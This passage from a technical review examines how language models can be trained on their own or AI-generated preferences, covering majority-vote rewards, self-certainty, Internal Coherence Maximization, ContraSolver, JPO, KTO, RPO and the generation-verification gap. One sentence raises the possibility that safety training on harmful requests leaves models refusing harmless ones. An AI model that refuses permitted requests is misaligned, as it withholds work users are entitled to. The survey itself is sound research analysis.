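| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
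| Qwen3-8B, thinking mode off | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

After training, single answers from Qwen2.5-Math-7B were more accurate than a vote among 64 of its answers had been before training. On MATH-500, the model was almost as accurate as one trained with the correct answers.

Some of this improvement probably comes from learning to finish an answer. Zuo and colleagues split MATH-500 by difficulty and trained the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math on each part separately. On the easiest problems, training cut the average answer length from 2,339 tokens, with a limit of 3,072, to 624 and raised accuracy from 25.9% to 71.2%. The original model was nearly as accurate on the hardest problems (22.3%), which suggests that something other than difficulty was lowering its accuracy on the easiest ones. Training raised accuracy on the hardest problems only to 39.2%,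 and Zuo and colleagues attribute the smaller gain to a lack of prior knowledge.

*Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (Gorbett and Shirazi, 2026) cites work in which Qwen-Math models improved even with random rewards. The smaller gains for Llama are therefore safer evidence that the votes themselves help.

### When the vote is wrong

A wrong vote may do little harm if the wrong answers are scattered, because most of them still correctly get a reward of zero. The danger is a wrong answer that many samples share. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how such an answer's share of the vote grows from round to round, and adds checks by outside tools that can overrule the vote. These checks have to test the step that went wrong. A calculator would confirm that 65% of 40 is 26, but that wouldn't reveal the mistake of adding the two discounts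 to get 35%.

*Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tracks two figures for each question that need no answer key. The match rate is the leading answer's share of the votes (0.625 in the example), and the flip rate is how often the leading answer has changed in recent steps. These figures can reveal an unstable vote, but a mistake the model makes consistently would have a high match rate and a low flip rate, just like a correct answer.

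Other proposals change what the vote is based on or which questions it is used for. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticises majority voting for discarding everything except the winner, since a vote of 33 to 31 produces the same label as one of 60 to 4. *SelectTTRL* (October 2026) keeps TTRL's reward but trains only on selected questions. Co-rewarding (2025) uses the majority answer to one wording of a question to reward answers to another wording. This can correct mistakes caused by a particular phrasing, but a model that misunderstands successive discounts would probably get both versions wrong.

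### Rewarding certainty

Intuitor, the method in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025), needs no vote. It has the model write several answers to each prompt and gives GRPO the model's certainty about each answer as the reward. This self-certainty is an average over the answer's tokens:

$$\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(U \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

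$U$ is a distribution that gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability, and $y_{<t}$ is the part of the answer before token $t$. If the vocabulary has four tokens and each has a probability of 0.25, the value is 0. If one token has a probability of 0.7 and the others have 0.1 each, the value is 0.43. If those probabilities are 0.97 and 0.01, it is 2.08.

Self-certainty can be computed for any text, but a confident mistake would also get a high reward. Wen and colleagues point out that studies of confidence rewards focused mainly on mathematics and code, and used particular Qwen models.

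### Textbook exercises and olympiad problems

In *StudyBench*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether what models learn from these rewards carries over to harder problems. They trained models on exercises from eleven physics textbooks, then tested them on other difficult exercises from the same books and on olympiad problems. The table shows the percentage of sub-problems each model solved at least once in eight attempts.

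| Training | Qwen3-8B, textbook | Qwen3-8B, olympiad | Llama-3.2-3B, textbook | Llama-3.2-3B, olympiad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29.4 | 56.4 | 14.4 | 14.9 |
| TTRL | 38.8 | 58.6 | 12.9 | 19.8 |
| Intuitor | 38.2 | 58.2 | 16.8 | 20.6 |
| GRPO with the correct answers | 38.8 | 57.0 | 14.1 | 22.7 |

Training Qwen3-8B with either label-free reward worked about as well on the textbook exercises as training it with the correct answers. None of the three methods clearly improved scores on the olympiad problems, where the untrained model's score varied by about two points between repeated tests. Poor transfer is therefore not specific to label-free rewards.

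The textbooks contained much of what Qwen3-8B needed. When another model wrote hints based on them, it solved 86% of the olympiad sub-problems. More training didn't close the gap either; Intuitor's score on the textbook exercises peaked and then declined.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the other models confirm this pattern, but the Llama results show the opposite. The Llama model hardly improved on the textbook exercises, while its olympiad score rose by five to eight points.

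These experiments cover mathematics and physics. The evidence for code in this group comes from explicit self-grading. *Self-Verified Distillation* (Lee and Liang, 2026) trained Qwen3-4B only on solutions that the model had approved every time in repeated checks, and its coding score rose by 8.3 points.

### Internal Coherence Maximization

Majority voting doesn't suit open-ended answers such as laundry advice. Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM) instead looks for agreement between labels on different questions. Wen and colleagues turn each item into a claim that is either true or false, such as "Response A is more helpful and harmless than Response B". The algorithm then searches for the set of labels $D$ with the highest score:

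$$U(D) = \alpha \sum_i \log P_\theta\big(y_i \mid x_i,\, D \setminus (x_i,y_i)\big) - \mathcal{I}(D)$$

Here $x_i$ is a claim and $y_i$ its label. The sum, called mutual predictability, measures how much probability a pretrained model assigns to each label, given all the other labelled claims. $\mathcal{I}(D)$ counts contradictions between labels, and $\alpha$ sets the relative weight of the two terms.

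An example set has four claims. One is that the detailed wine stain answer is more helpful than the vague one, and another is that the vague answer is more helpful. The other two are the same claims about answers on candle wax.

- Marking all four true is easy to predict but creates two contradictions.
- Preferring the detailed answer for wine and the vague one for wax avoids contradictions, but the labels follow no common rule.
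- Preferring the detailed answer both times does well on both terms.

Preferring the vague answer both times is as consistent as preferring the specific one. It scores lower only if the model has already learned that "helpful" usually means specific, so ICM's standard for helpfulness comes from pretraining.

Checking every possible set of labels would take far too long, so ICM builds one up gradually:

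1. It gives random labels to a few claims, typically eight.
2. It picks another claim, favouring those related to claims that already have labels.
3. It gives this claim the label that the model finds most probable in light of the others.
4. If two labels contradict each other, it tries the consistent alternatives and keeps the one with the highest score.
5. It keeps the new set if the score has risen. If the score has fallen by $\delta$, it keeps the set with probability $e^{-\delta/T}$, where $T$ shrinks as the search continues.

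Step 5 lets the search recover from poor early labels. With the published settings, a change that lowers the score by 2 has an 82% chance of being accepted at the first iteration and a 21% chance at iteration 1,000. Starting with eight wrong labels reduced accuracy only moderately.

Wen and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama base models on the labels. The table compares their accuracy with that of models trained on other labels.

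| Task | Model size | Benchmark or human labels | GPT-4o labels | ICM labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this maths solution correct? (GSM8K) | 8B | 78.1 | 75.1 | 77.0 |
| Is this claim true? (TruthfulQA) | 70B | 92.0 | 81.9 | 90.9 |
| Which answer is more helpful and harmless? (Alpaca) | 70B | 65.5 | 65.2 | 68.0 |

ICM nearly matched the benchmark's own labels on the first two tasks. Its labels also worked better than equally accurate labels with random errors, probably because they fit the model's existing understanding better. But for the same reason, ICM can't correct a misunderstanding or, as with the poems about the sun, teach a preference that the model lacks.

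*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) explains this limit theoretically. These methods succeed when the pretrained model already closely approximates the process that produced the data. The paper therefore calls the whole pipeline, including pretraining, semi-supervised.

### Evidence on helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness

The Alpaca result is the most direct evidence that agreement can replace human preference labels. ICM's advantage is slightly smaller than the table suggests, because each human training label came from one person, while the test used the majority view of four. With 933 test pairs, each score also has a sampling error of about 1.5 points, so the 2.5-point lead could be partly chance. Still, ICM did at least about as well as ordinary human labels. It needed the rule against contradictions to do so, because without it the search almost always gave every claim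 the same label.

TruthfulQA is the only separate evidence on honesty, and it measures only whether a model can recognise false claims. A model that can do this may still make false claims in its own answers. With the 8-billion-parameter model, ICM also fell somewhat short of the benchmark's labels on this task.

Wen and colleagues then trained a complete assistant. They used a version of ICM adapted to long texts to label which answer in each of 5,000 pairs was "more helpful, harmless, and honest", and trained the base version of Claude 4 Sonnet on these labels to make a reward model. Reinforcement learning with it produced an assistant that on average matched one trained with Anthropic's human labels. It scored higher on chat and safety but lower on mathematics and code, where the researchers suspect the human labels were better.

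The result is impressive, but all the scores came from a reward model based on Claude 4 Opus. That reward model may share preferences with Claude 4 Sonnet that people don't have, and the researchers report no human comparison of the two assistants. They also say that people would still have to check whether the model interprets its principles as intended.

*ContraSolver* (Zhang, Yin and Wan, 2024) looks for contradictions among a model's comparisons of several answers to one prompt, and uses the model's confidence in each comparison to resolve them. Suppose the model prefers the detailed wine stain answer to a short one with a confidence of 0.9, the short one to the vague one with 0.8, and the vague one to the detailed one with 0.55. No ranking fits all three comparisons, so ContraSolver treats the least confident one as the mistake and trains with DPO on the other two.

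The table shows the percentage of harmless answers to two sets of harmful requests. "Random" and "most confident" are other ways of choosing the same number of pairs.

| Training pairs | Llama-2-7B-chat, AdvBench | Llama-2-7B-chat, MaliciousInstruct | Vicuna-7B, AdvBench | Vicuna-7B, MaliciousInstruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.8 | 62.0 | 7.9 | 7.0 |
| Random | 71.9 | 70.0 | 21.2 | 20.0 |
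| Most confident | 86.0 | 83.0 | 21.4 | 13.0 |
| ContraSolver | 90.0 | 84.0 | 21.7 | 21.0 |

ContraSolver helped Llama far more than random pairs did, but on these tests it gave Vicuna almost no extra benefit. With Llama, it may mainly have strengthened judgements the model had already learned from Meta's human labels. The tests contain only harmful requests, so they can't show whether the models started refusing harmless ones. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has scientifically validated their assumption that more confident preferences are more reliable.

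### Entropy as a measure of quality

Entropy measures how widely a model's probability is spread over possible next tokens, so low entropy means high confidence. Zhao, Bai and Zhao (2025), in *GEM*, argue that good reasoning explores alternatives before reaching a firm conclusion. GEM (generative entropy-guided preference modelling) scores each answer accordingly:

$$S(a) = -H_{\mathrm{final}} + \lambda\, \bar{H}_{\mathrm{top}}$$

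$H_{\mathrm{final}}$ is the entropy at the final answer, $\bar{H}_{\mathrm{top}}$ is the average entropy of the most uncertain tokens in the reasoning, and $\lambda$ is a weight. With $\lambda$ at 0.5, a response with a final-answer entropy of 0.2 and a reasoning average of 1.5 scores 0.55. If the reasoning were more certain, with an average of 0.4, the score would be 0.

GEM is a few-shot method that still starts from 3,000 human preference pairs. It agreed with medical experts on 78.2% of 500 comparisons, compared with 70.1% for DPO. This suggests that entropy can make a small set of human labels more useful, but it doesn't show that entropy can replace them.

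Cross-model entropy measures how predictable an answer is to a second model. Gorbett and Shirazi reward a model for writing text that a separate, frozen verifier gives a high probability per token. They trained models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters on open-ended prompts, with a larger Gemma model as the verifier. In comparisons judged by two language models, the trained models beat their starting versions 52.5% to 71.4% of the time.

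Most of the useful signal seems to come from what the verifier has learned. With Qwen2.5-0.5B, the win rate was 55.8% using a verifier with random weights, 63.0% using a copy of the model itself and 70.0% using the best verifier. Since the best verifier was already instruction-tuned, using it is closer to learning from a stronger model than to self-alignment. The reward also favours predictable text, so a bland suggestion to use a stain remover might score higher than more specific advice.

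Gorbett and Shirazi say that their method matches DPO, but their model won only 44.0% of direct comparisons with the DPO version. The two were closer against a third model, winning 36.2% and 37.6% of the time. They also report beating a reward based on the model's own entropy, but say elsewhere that they didn't run such a baseline, so that comparison needs confirmation.

The team with the 8-billion-parameter model would have to sample dozens of answers to each arithmetic prompt to use majority voting. For its open-ended prompts, it could label answer pairs with ICM, using the base version of its model. It should check 200 of those labels by hand, because the published helpfulness result came from a model almost nine times as large.

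## Comparing answers to different prompts: joint preference optimisation

Most of the methods described so far rank two answers to the same prompt, but people can also compare answers to different prompts. Suppose a model gives the detailed steps for the wine stain but, when asked how to remove candle wax from a tablecloth, writes "Try a cleaning product." Most people would say the first answer serves its prompt better, although neither could replace the other.

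Bansal, Suvarna and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges*, collect such judgements and train on them with a method called joint preference optimisation (JPO). In one example, annotators had rejected two answers to different prompts. The first, to a question about a dog that scratches but has no fleas, blamed dry skin and suggested a bath, and lost to an answer that recommended a vet. The second, to a request for chili recipes, said that the assistant has no cooking experience, and lost to an answer that asked what kind of chili the user wanted. Ordinary preference data marks both as rejected, so it doesn't show which is better. When annotators compared the two directly, they preferred the bath advice because it at least answered its question.

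Joint comparison needs only one answer per prompt, which helps where second answers are hard to get, as in languages with few speakers. It also allows far more comparisons. With 1,000 prompts and one answer to each, there are 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 possible comparisons, while same-prompt comparison allows none. If the judgements are consistent, most of these comparisons are redundant, because fewer than 9,000 well-chosen ones are enough to rank all 1,000 answers and so determine the results of the rest.

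### The loss and its prompt terms

JPO raises the probability of the chosen prompt and answer together, compared with the rejected prompt and answer:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{JPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(x_w,y_w)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_w,y_w)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(x_l,y_l)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_l,y_l)}\right)\right]$$

Here $x_w$ is the prompt of the chosen answer and $x_l$ is the prompt of the rejected one. The equation in the paper lacks the minus sign at the front, so minimising it as printed would train the model to favour the rejected answer.

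The joint probability $\pi(x,y)$ is the probability that the model would write the prompt itself and then the answer. It equals $\pi(x)\,\pi(y \mid x)$, so the margin splits into two parts:

$$\beta\big[(\rho_w - \rho_l) + (\kappa_w - \kappa_l)\big], \qquad \kappa_w = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(x_w)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_w)}, \qquad \kappa_l = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(x_l)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_l)}$$

The answer log-ratios $\rho_w$ and $\rho_l$ are defined as in DPO, except that each is computed with its own prompt. If the two prompts are the same, $\kappa_w$ and $\kappa_l$ cancel, leaving the DPO loss.

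Suppose the answer log-ratios are +1 and −1, the prompt log-ratios are +0.5 and −0.5, and $\beta$ is 0.1. The answers contribute 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 to the margin and the prompts contribute 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, so a third of the margin comes from the prompts. The loss is 0.55, compared with 0.60 if only the answers counted.

The model can therefore lower its loss by becoming more likely to write the wine stain question and less likely to write the wax question. This doesn't help users, who write the prompts themselves. The effect could be large for tasks such as summarising, because a forum post is much longer than its summary and the loss weights the tokens of both equally.

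Bansal and colleagues call the prompt terms a correction factor, and the derivation of DPO shows what they can correct. The sum $Z(x)$ in that derivation doesn't cancel when the prompts differ. If we treat prompt and answer as a single text, however, the same derivation gives one sum $Z$ for all prompts, which cancels in every comparison. The best policy then satisfies

$$\log \frac{\pi^*(x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)} = \log Z(x) - \log Z$$

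so a prompt becomes more probable if the reference model's answers to it tend to earn high rewards. Suppose nearly any answer about laundry beats nearly any answer about tax law, simply because laundry questions are easier. The prompt terms can absorb that advantage, leaving the answer terms to show which answers are good for their own prompts. But a single joint comparison fixes only the total margin, so the model may divide it differently. Mixing in same-prompt pairs helps, because their loss depends on the answer terms alone.

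The paper reports no run without the prompt terms, so their practical effect is unknown. Code written for DPO normally computes only the probabilities of the answers, so a team adapting it for JPO would have to add the probabilities of the prompts.

### Fifty thousand comparisons for $100

The prompts in the experiments were Reddit posts to be summarised and single-turn conversations from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. Each prompt came with two answers. For the joint comparisons, the researchers picked one of the two at random and paired it with an answer to another prompt from the same dataset.

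GPT-3.5-Turbo labelled about 50,000 comparisons for $100, roughly half between responses to the same prompt and half between responses to different prompts. For the second kind, called joint comparisons, the researchers instructed it to choose the better response given both prompts, based on accuracy, coherence and harmlessness. They presented every pair in both orders and counted a tie if the choice changed. About a third of each kind were ties, so joint comparisons were no less stable by this measure.

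People also judged 2,000 comparisons, at a cost of $720, to check agreement:

| Dataset and comparison | Agreement between people | Agreement between people and GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, same prompt | 69% | 63% |
| Summaries, different prompts | 62% | 60% |
| Helpful dialogue, same prompt | 70.1% | 72% |
| Helpful dialogue, different prompts | 68.8% | 71% |

The paper reports 68% average agreement between people on joint comparisons, but the two figures in the table average 65.4%. Joint comparison therefore seems somewhat harder for summaries and about as hard for dialogue.

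The joint labels contain new information. When both answers had won against their same-prompt rivals, or both had lost, annotators preferred one of them 71% of the time. When one had won and the other had lost, annotators preferred the earlier winner only about half the time. The earlier loser won 19% of these comparisons and 28% were ties, averaged over human and model labels. This can happen because the rejected answer may have lost to an excellent one, or the chosen answer may have beaten a terrible one. Assuming that chosen answers beat rejected answers to other prompts would therefore produce many wrong labels.

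### What JPO achieved

Bansal and colleagues trained an SFT version of Mistral-7B on both kinds of comparison. GPT-3.5-Turbo then compared the model's answers to 500 new prompts with the datasets' reference answers. The table shows how often the model won.

| Training | Summaries | Helpful dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 43.8% | 57.4% |
| DPO, same-prompt comparisons | 67.7% | 71.7% |
| KTO | 71.4% | 71.5% |
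| JPO, both kinds | 72.9% | 75.0% |
| JPO, joint comparisons alone | 71.7% | not given |
| JPO, half of each, same total as DPO | 71.9% | not given |

JPO beat DPO by 5.2 points on summaries and 3.3 on dialogue, although the same model labelled the training data and judged the results. JPO had about twice as many comparisons as DPO in these main runs, but without that advantage (last row) it still led by 4.2 points on summaries. Joint comparisons can therefore replace same-prompt ones, at least for summaries, where the task is the same for every prompt.

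JPO's lead over KTO on summaries is much smaller. KTO, which learns from answers marked good or bad, came within half a point of JPO with equal amounts of each kind of comparison. Much of JPO's advantage over DPO on this task may therefore be available without collecting joint comparisons.

With joint pairs from the summary dataset, the win rate rose from 42.4% with 100 comparisons to 71.7% with 9,000, but it changed by less than a percentage point after 4,000. Training on 100 comparisons did not improve on SFT, which scored 46.6% at the same sampling temperature. The number of possible comparisons grows quadratically, but this is less useful than it seems unless someone finds a way to pick the informative ones.

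JPO also beat DPO by 1.8 points on AlpacaEval 2.0 with length control, but this experiment did not use joint labels. Bansal, Suvarna and colleagues (2025) instead matched chosen answers from the existing UltraFeedback dataset with rejected answers to other prompts, as they explain in the appendix to the peer-reviewed version of *Comparing Bad Apples to Good Oranges*. The agreement study suggests that many labels made this way would be wrong or arbitrary.

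There is also a mathematical reason to expect regrouping to have little effect. At the start of training, every pair has a weight of 0.5. If each answer is used once, each prompt appears once on the chosen side and once on the rejected side, so the prompt terms cancel over the whole dataset and the average update is identical to DPO's. Any difference must arise later, as the weights diverge, or come from the training settings.

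### KTO: marking single answers as good or bad

Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO) drops comparisons altogether. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, named it after two psychologists who studied how people weigh gains and losses against a reference point. Each training example is one prompt with one answer, marked desirable or undesirable. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KTO}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\lambda_y - v(x,y)\big], \qquad v(x,y) = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\beta(\rho - z_0)\big) & \text{if desirable} \\ \lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\beta(z_0 - \rho)\big) & \text{if undesirable} \end{cases}$$

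where $\rho$ is the answer's log-ratio, and $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ weight the two kinds of example ($\lambda_y$ stands for whichever applies). The reference point $z_0$ is the KL divergence between the policy and the reference model. Ethayarajh and colleagues estimate it by matching the answers in a batch with the wrong prompts and averaging their log-ratios, with a minimum of zero. If training makes all kinds of answers more probable at once, $z_0$ rises too, and the model gains nothing.

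In the first DPO example, the log-ratios were +2 for the detailed wine stain answer and −3 for the vague one. With $\beta$ at 0.1, $z_0$ at 1 and both weights at 1, the detailed answer has a value of $\sigma(0.1)$, or 0.52, and a loss of 0.48. The vague one has a value of $\sigma(0.4)$, or 0.60, and a loss of 0.40. The two losses share a reference point but don't otherwise depend on each other, so each could be computed even if the other answer were missing from the data.

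DPO gives the most weight to examples where the model disagrees with the label, whereas KTO's weight is largest near the reference point and shrinks in both directions. For example, an answer marked desirable with $\beta(\rho - z_0) = -5$ gets less than 3% of the maximum weight. This protects against bad labels, but it can also keep the model from learning difficult examples that are correctly labelled.

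When Ethayarajh and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on UltraFeedback, it scored 53.5% on GSM8K with KTO and 40.0% with DPO. With only one answer from each pair, which halved the data, KTO still scored 50.0%. On Open Assistant conversations, KTO with one answer per prompt used 72% less data than DPO and won 63.1% of comparisons with the SFT targets, while DPO won 60.0%. That gap is within the margin of error, so it is safer to conclude only that KTO did about as well as DPO.

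KTO doesn't need equal numbers of good and bad examples. When Ethayarajh and colleagues discarded 90% of the desirable examples for Llama-7B and raised $\lambda_D$ to compensate, KTO still outperformed DPO. They recommend KTO for data already marked good or bad, and for noisy or contradictory preferences. They expect DPO to work better with clean, consistent pairs.

If two answers are both good, KTO gives them the same label, while JPO can record that one is better. However, JPO requires someone to compare the two answers.

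### Relative Preference Optimization: reusing existing pairs

*Relative Preference Optimization* (RPO; Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) stays closer to DPO. RPO takes a batch of existing preference pairs and compares every chosen answer with every rejected answer, including those to other prompts. A batch of eight pairs yields 64 comparisons, including the eight that DPO would use and 56 that nobody has labelled.

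To avoid comparing answers to unrelated prompts, RPO weights each comparison by how similar the prompts are:

$$s_{ij} = \omega_{ij}\,\beta\,(\rho_{w,i} - \rho_{l,j}), \qquad \omega_{ij} = \frac{e^{-d_{ij}/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{-d_{ik}/\tau}}$$

The loss is the average of $-\log \sigma(s_{ij})$. An embedding model measures the distance $d_{ij}$ between prompts $i$ and $j$, and $\tau$ controls how quickly the weights fall with distance. Suppose the chosen wine stain answer is compared with rejected answers to the same question (distance 0), the wax question (0.4) and a question about tax law (0.9). With $\tau$ at 0.5, the weights are 0.62, 0.28 and 0.10.

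RPO has no prompt terms, so the differences in $Z(x)$ remain. Yin and colleagues argue that similar prompts have similar values of $Z(x)$ and that pairs of dissimilar prompts get little weight. They list the assumption of a constant $Z(x)$ as a limitation, along with the dependence on the embedding model and the number of pairs that fit in GPU memory.

The weights turned out to be essential. GPT-4 compared answers from Mistral-7B, trained on HH-RLHF, with the dataset's preferred answers:

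| Training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| DPO | 72.26% |
| RPO, all comparisons weighted equally | 68.36% |
| RPO, 80% of the weight on same-prompt pairs | 69.92% |
| RPO, weighted by similarity, pairs split up | 75.00% |
| RPO, weighted by similarity, pairs kept together | 78.52% |

Training on indiscriminate comparisons across prompts produced a worse model than DPO did. This result fits the finding that chosen answers often fail to beat rejected answers to other prompts, but it seems to conflict with JPO's small gain on AlpacaEval, where the pairing also ignored similarity. The two studies differ in their data, tests and treatment of the prompt terms, and neither shows which difference matters.

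### The comparison and the source of the label

| Method | Answers needed per prompt | Label needed |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | Two | Which answer is better |
| JPO | One | Which answer serves its own prompt better |
| KTO | One | Whether the answer is good or bad |
| RPO | One or two | Which answer is better, or whether each is good or bad |

JPO changes which comparisons are collected but doesn't specify who makes them. In the main experiments, a separate model, GPT-3.5-Turbo, provided the training labels, so they were AI feedback. KTO and RPO used existing datasets labelled by people or other models. The three losses neither require nor rule out self-generated preferences. Ethayarajh and colleagues mention using KTO to train a model on its own newly generated answers as future work.

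A model that grades its own answers could supply joint labels without extra grading, since an answer with five points and an answer to another prompt with two already form a pair. However, the grades would have to mean the same thing for every prompt. If the model gives laundry answers one point more than tax answers of the same quality, the extra point cancels out in a comparison of two laundry answers but could decide the label in a comparison of a laundry answer with a tax answer.

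People have a similar problem when the prompts are very different. Bansal and colleagues give the example of comparing an answer about cooking fried rice with one about stealing a neighbour's wifi. The model should help with the first request and refuse the second, so annotators may favour whichever behaviour they generally like more. Bansal and colleagues suggest choosing prompts similar enough to compare, and RPO's results also support this.

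The team with the 8-billion-parameter model would need one answer to each prompt and a judge to make about 6,000 joint comparisons, of which roughly 4,000 might remain after ties are removed. If the team wants to use its own model as the judge, it should first check 200 joint comparisons by hand, because a model that can rank two answers about laundry may not be able to compare an answer about laundry with one about tax.

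## Why a model can learn from its own judgements, and how far

One objection to training on self-generated preferences is that a model can't teach itself what it doesn't know. The formal version of this is the data-processing inequality from information theory, by which processing data can't add information about anything outside the data. Generating answers, grading them and training on the grades is processing. If nothing in the model's weights or prompts indicates that hot water sets a wine stain, no number of self-graded answers will supply that fact.

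A model may contain information that it can't easily use. Asked for two factors of 8,051, it may fail to find any, yet it can confirm with a single multiplication that 83 × 97 is 8,051. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, call such information "hidden knowledge". On their account, self-training adds no information but makes existing knowledge easier to use.

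### The gap between generating and judging

How much a model can gain from its own judgement is measurable. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, define the generation-verification gap as

$$\mathrm{gap}(f,g) = J(f_g) - J(f)$$

where $J(f)$ is the average quality of the answers from model $f$, and $f_g$ is the same model after a judge $g$ has filtered or reweighted its answers. In self-training, $f$ and $g$ are the same model. The relative gap divides the improvement on each prompt by the largest improvement possible there.

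Suppose a model has a 40% chance of answering any given question correctly. It writes four answers, and a judge marks each one right or wrong. The model then returns a random answer from those the judge approved, or from all four if the judge approved none.

Suppose a model answers correctly 40% of the time, samples four answers, and returns one that its judge approves, or a random one if the judge approves none. If the judge is 80% accurate on both right and wrong answers, 32% of all answers are right and approved (0.4 × 0.8), and 12% are wrong and approved (0.6 × 0.2), so 73% of approved answers are right. The judge rejects all four about 10% of the time, and a random pick is then right only 14% of the time. Overall, the model returns a correct answer 67% of the time.

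| Judge's accuracy | Correct after picking from four | Gap, percentage points | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 31.8% | −8.2 | −14% |
| 50% | 40.0% | 0 | 0% |
| 60% | 48.6% | 8.6 | 14% |
| 80% | 67.0% | 27.0 | 45% |
| 100% | 87.0% | 47.0 | 78% |

Even a 60% judge helps, but the example rests on two generous assumptions. The first is that the model has a 40% chance of answering any question correctly. If it always got the same 40% of questions right and the rest wrong, its four answers to each question would be equally good, and no judge could improve on them. The second is that the judge's mistakes are unrelated to the model's. A model that wrongly applies both discounts to a shirt's original price will answer 26 dollars and then approve that answer when it acts as the judge.

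Song and colleagues measured the gap in base models from the Qwen, Llama and Yi families, using 128 answers per question. On mathematics problems, the relative gap grew with pretraining compute when the model reasoned in writing before scoring an answer. The smallest models had no gap with most ways of judging. Written reasoning produced a gap in every medium-sized and large model, but Llama 3.1 8B sometimes gained nothing when its score was the probability it gave to the word "Correct". Combining several kinds of check usually widened the gap. For Qwen-2 7B, it was 4.7 points with the best single check and 5.5 with all three.

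The gap also depends on the task. Qwen-2 72B answered 41% of a set of trivia questions correctly, and judging added at most 0.3 points, because checking a fact takes the same knowledge as recalling it. On small sudoku puzzles, judging raised the same model's accuracy from 8.8% to 25.8%, but the 7-billion-parameter version gained nothing. Open-ended advice involves both kinds of task. A model can check whether an answer about wine stains addresses the question and gives usable steps, but checking whether cold water is the right treatment is more like answering a trivia question.

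When the process was repeated on Qwen-1.5 models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds. Part of the first-round improvement in the two smaller models came from learning to put the answer in the required format, not from judging.

A better judge can reopen the gap, but the judge needs a source of improvement. Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, had Qwen3-8B revise its answers to very hard science questions using its own feedback. Accuracy was 1.5% without feedback and 2.1% with it. The model became much better at finding its mistakes when it was shown reference solutions, which supplied what its unaided judgement lacked. They then trained it to give the same feedback without seeing the solutions, and accuracy rose to 21.0%.

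### Sharpening: giving the best of many answers at once

Picking from four answers costs extra computation on every question, and training can remove that cost. If the team fine-tunes the model on the answers its judge picked, and the model learns to reproduce them faithfully, the model in the example will be right 67% of the time on its first attempt. Huang and colleagues call this sharpening. A sharpened model $\hat{\pi}$ puts most of its probability on the answers that the starting model rates highest:

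$$\hat{\pi}(x) \approx \arg\max_y\, r_{\mathrm{self}}(y \mid x)$$

Here $r_{\mathrm{self}}$ is any score that the starting model can compute without outside help. The proofs use the log-probability of the whole answer, $\log \pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y \mid x)$.

A model may not write its most probable answer, even if it picks the most probable token each time. Suppose it starts an answer with "Blot" 60% of the time and "Rinse" 40% of the time. After "Blot", it has four equally likely continuations, while after "Rinse", it writes the same continuation 90% of the time. Picking the most probable first token, "Blot", leads to an answer with a probability of 0.15, although the most probable answer starts with "Rinse" and has a probability of 0.36.

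Sharpening needs the best-rated answer to turn up in the samples. The coverage coefficient measures how rare it is:

$$C_{\mathrm{cov}} = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y^*(x) \mid x)}\right]$$

where $y^*(x)$ is the most probable answer to prompt $x$. If that answer has a probability of 0.1 for every prompt, the coefficient is 10. At 0.01 it is 100. Huang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any method that only samples answers and reads off their probabilities needs a number of samples that grows roughly in proportion to this coefficient. Reinforcement learning that deliberately explores unusual answers can do better, but only if the set of possible models has additional structure.

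In their experiments, picking the most probable of 50 sampled answers always beat a single random sample, but it beat choosing the most probable token at each step for only some combinations of model and task. Fine-tuning Phi-3.5-Mini on the picked answers raised its accuracy by a relative 19% on a set of mathematics problems, 12% on logic puzzles and 2% on school arithmetic, compared with the original model choosing the most probable token at each step. These figures are probably optimistic, because the researchers trained only combinations that already looked promising and reported each run's best checkpoint.

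Log-probability is a questionable reward for open-ended answers because it favours short ones, such as the vague answer about the wine stain. Huang and colleagues found that accuracy sometimes fell as they drew more samples, partly because the most probable answers were too short to include the reasoning. *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward* (2026) describes a related "triviality bias" when confidence is the reward for open-ended writing.

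### What the guarantees for self-rewarding prove

*Why Self-Rewarding Works*, from early 2026, extends this analysis to repeated rounds. In each round, the model writes $n$ pairs of answers, scores them and trains on the difference with a version of the DPO loss. After $T$ rounds, with high probability,

$$\mathbb{P}_x\big[\pi_T(y_T^*(x) \mid x) \le 1-\delta\big] \;\lesssim\; \frac{A + B_T}{\gamma\delta\sqrt{n}}, \qquad A = \sqrt{\frac{1}{c}}, \qquad B_T = \sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0}{(1+\sqrt{nc})^{T-1}}}$$

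The left side is the share of prompts for which the final model gives its own most probable answer, $y_T^*$, a probability of at most $1-\delta$. On the right, $\kappa_0$ is the coverage coefficient of the starting model, and the symbol $\lesssim$ hides constants and logarithms. The theorem assumes that:

- the set of possible models contains the exact solution to the training objective
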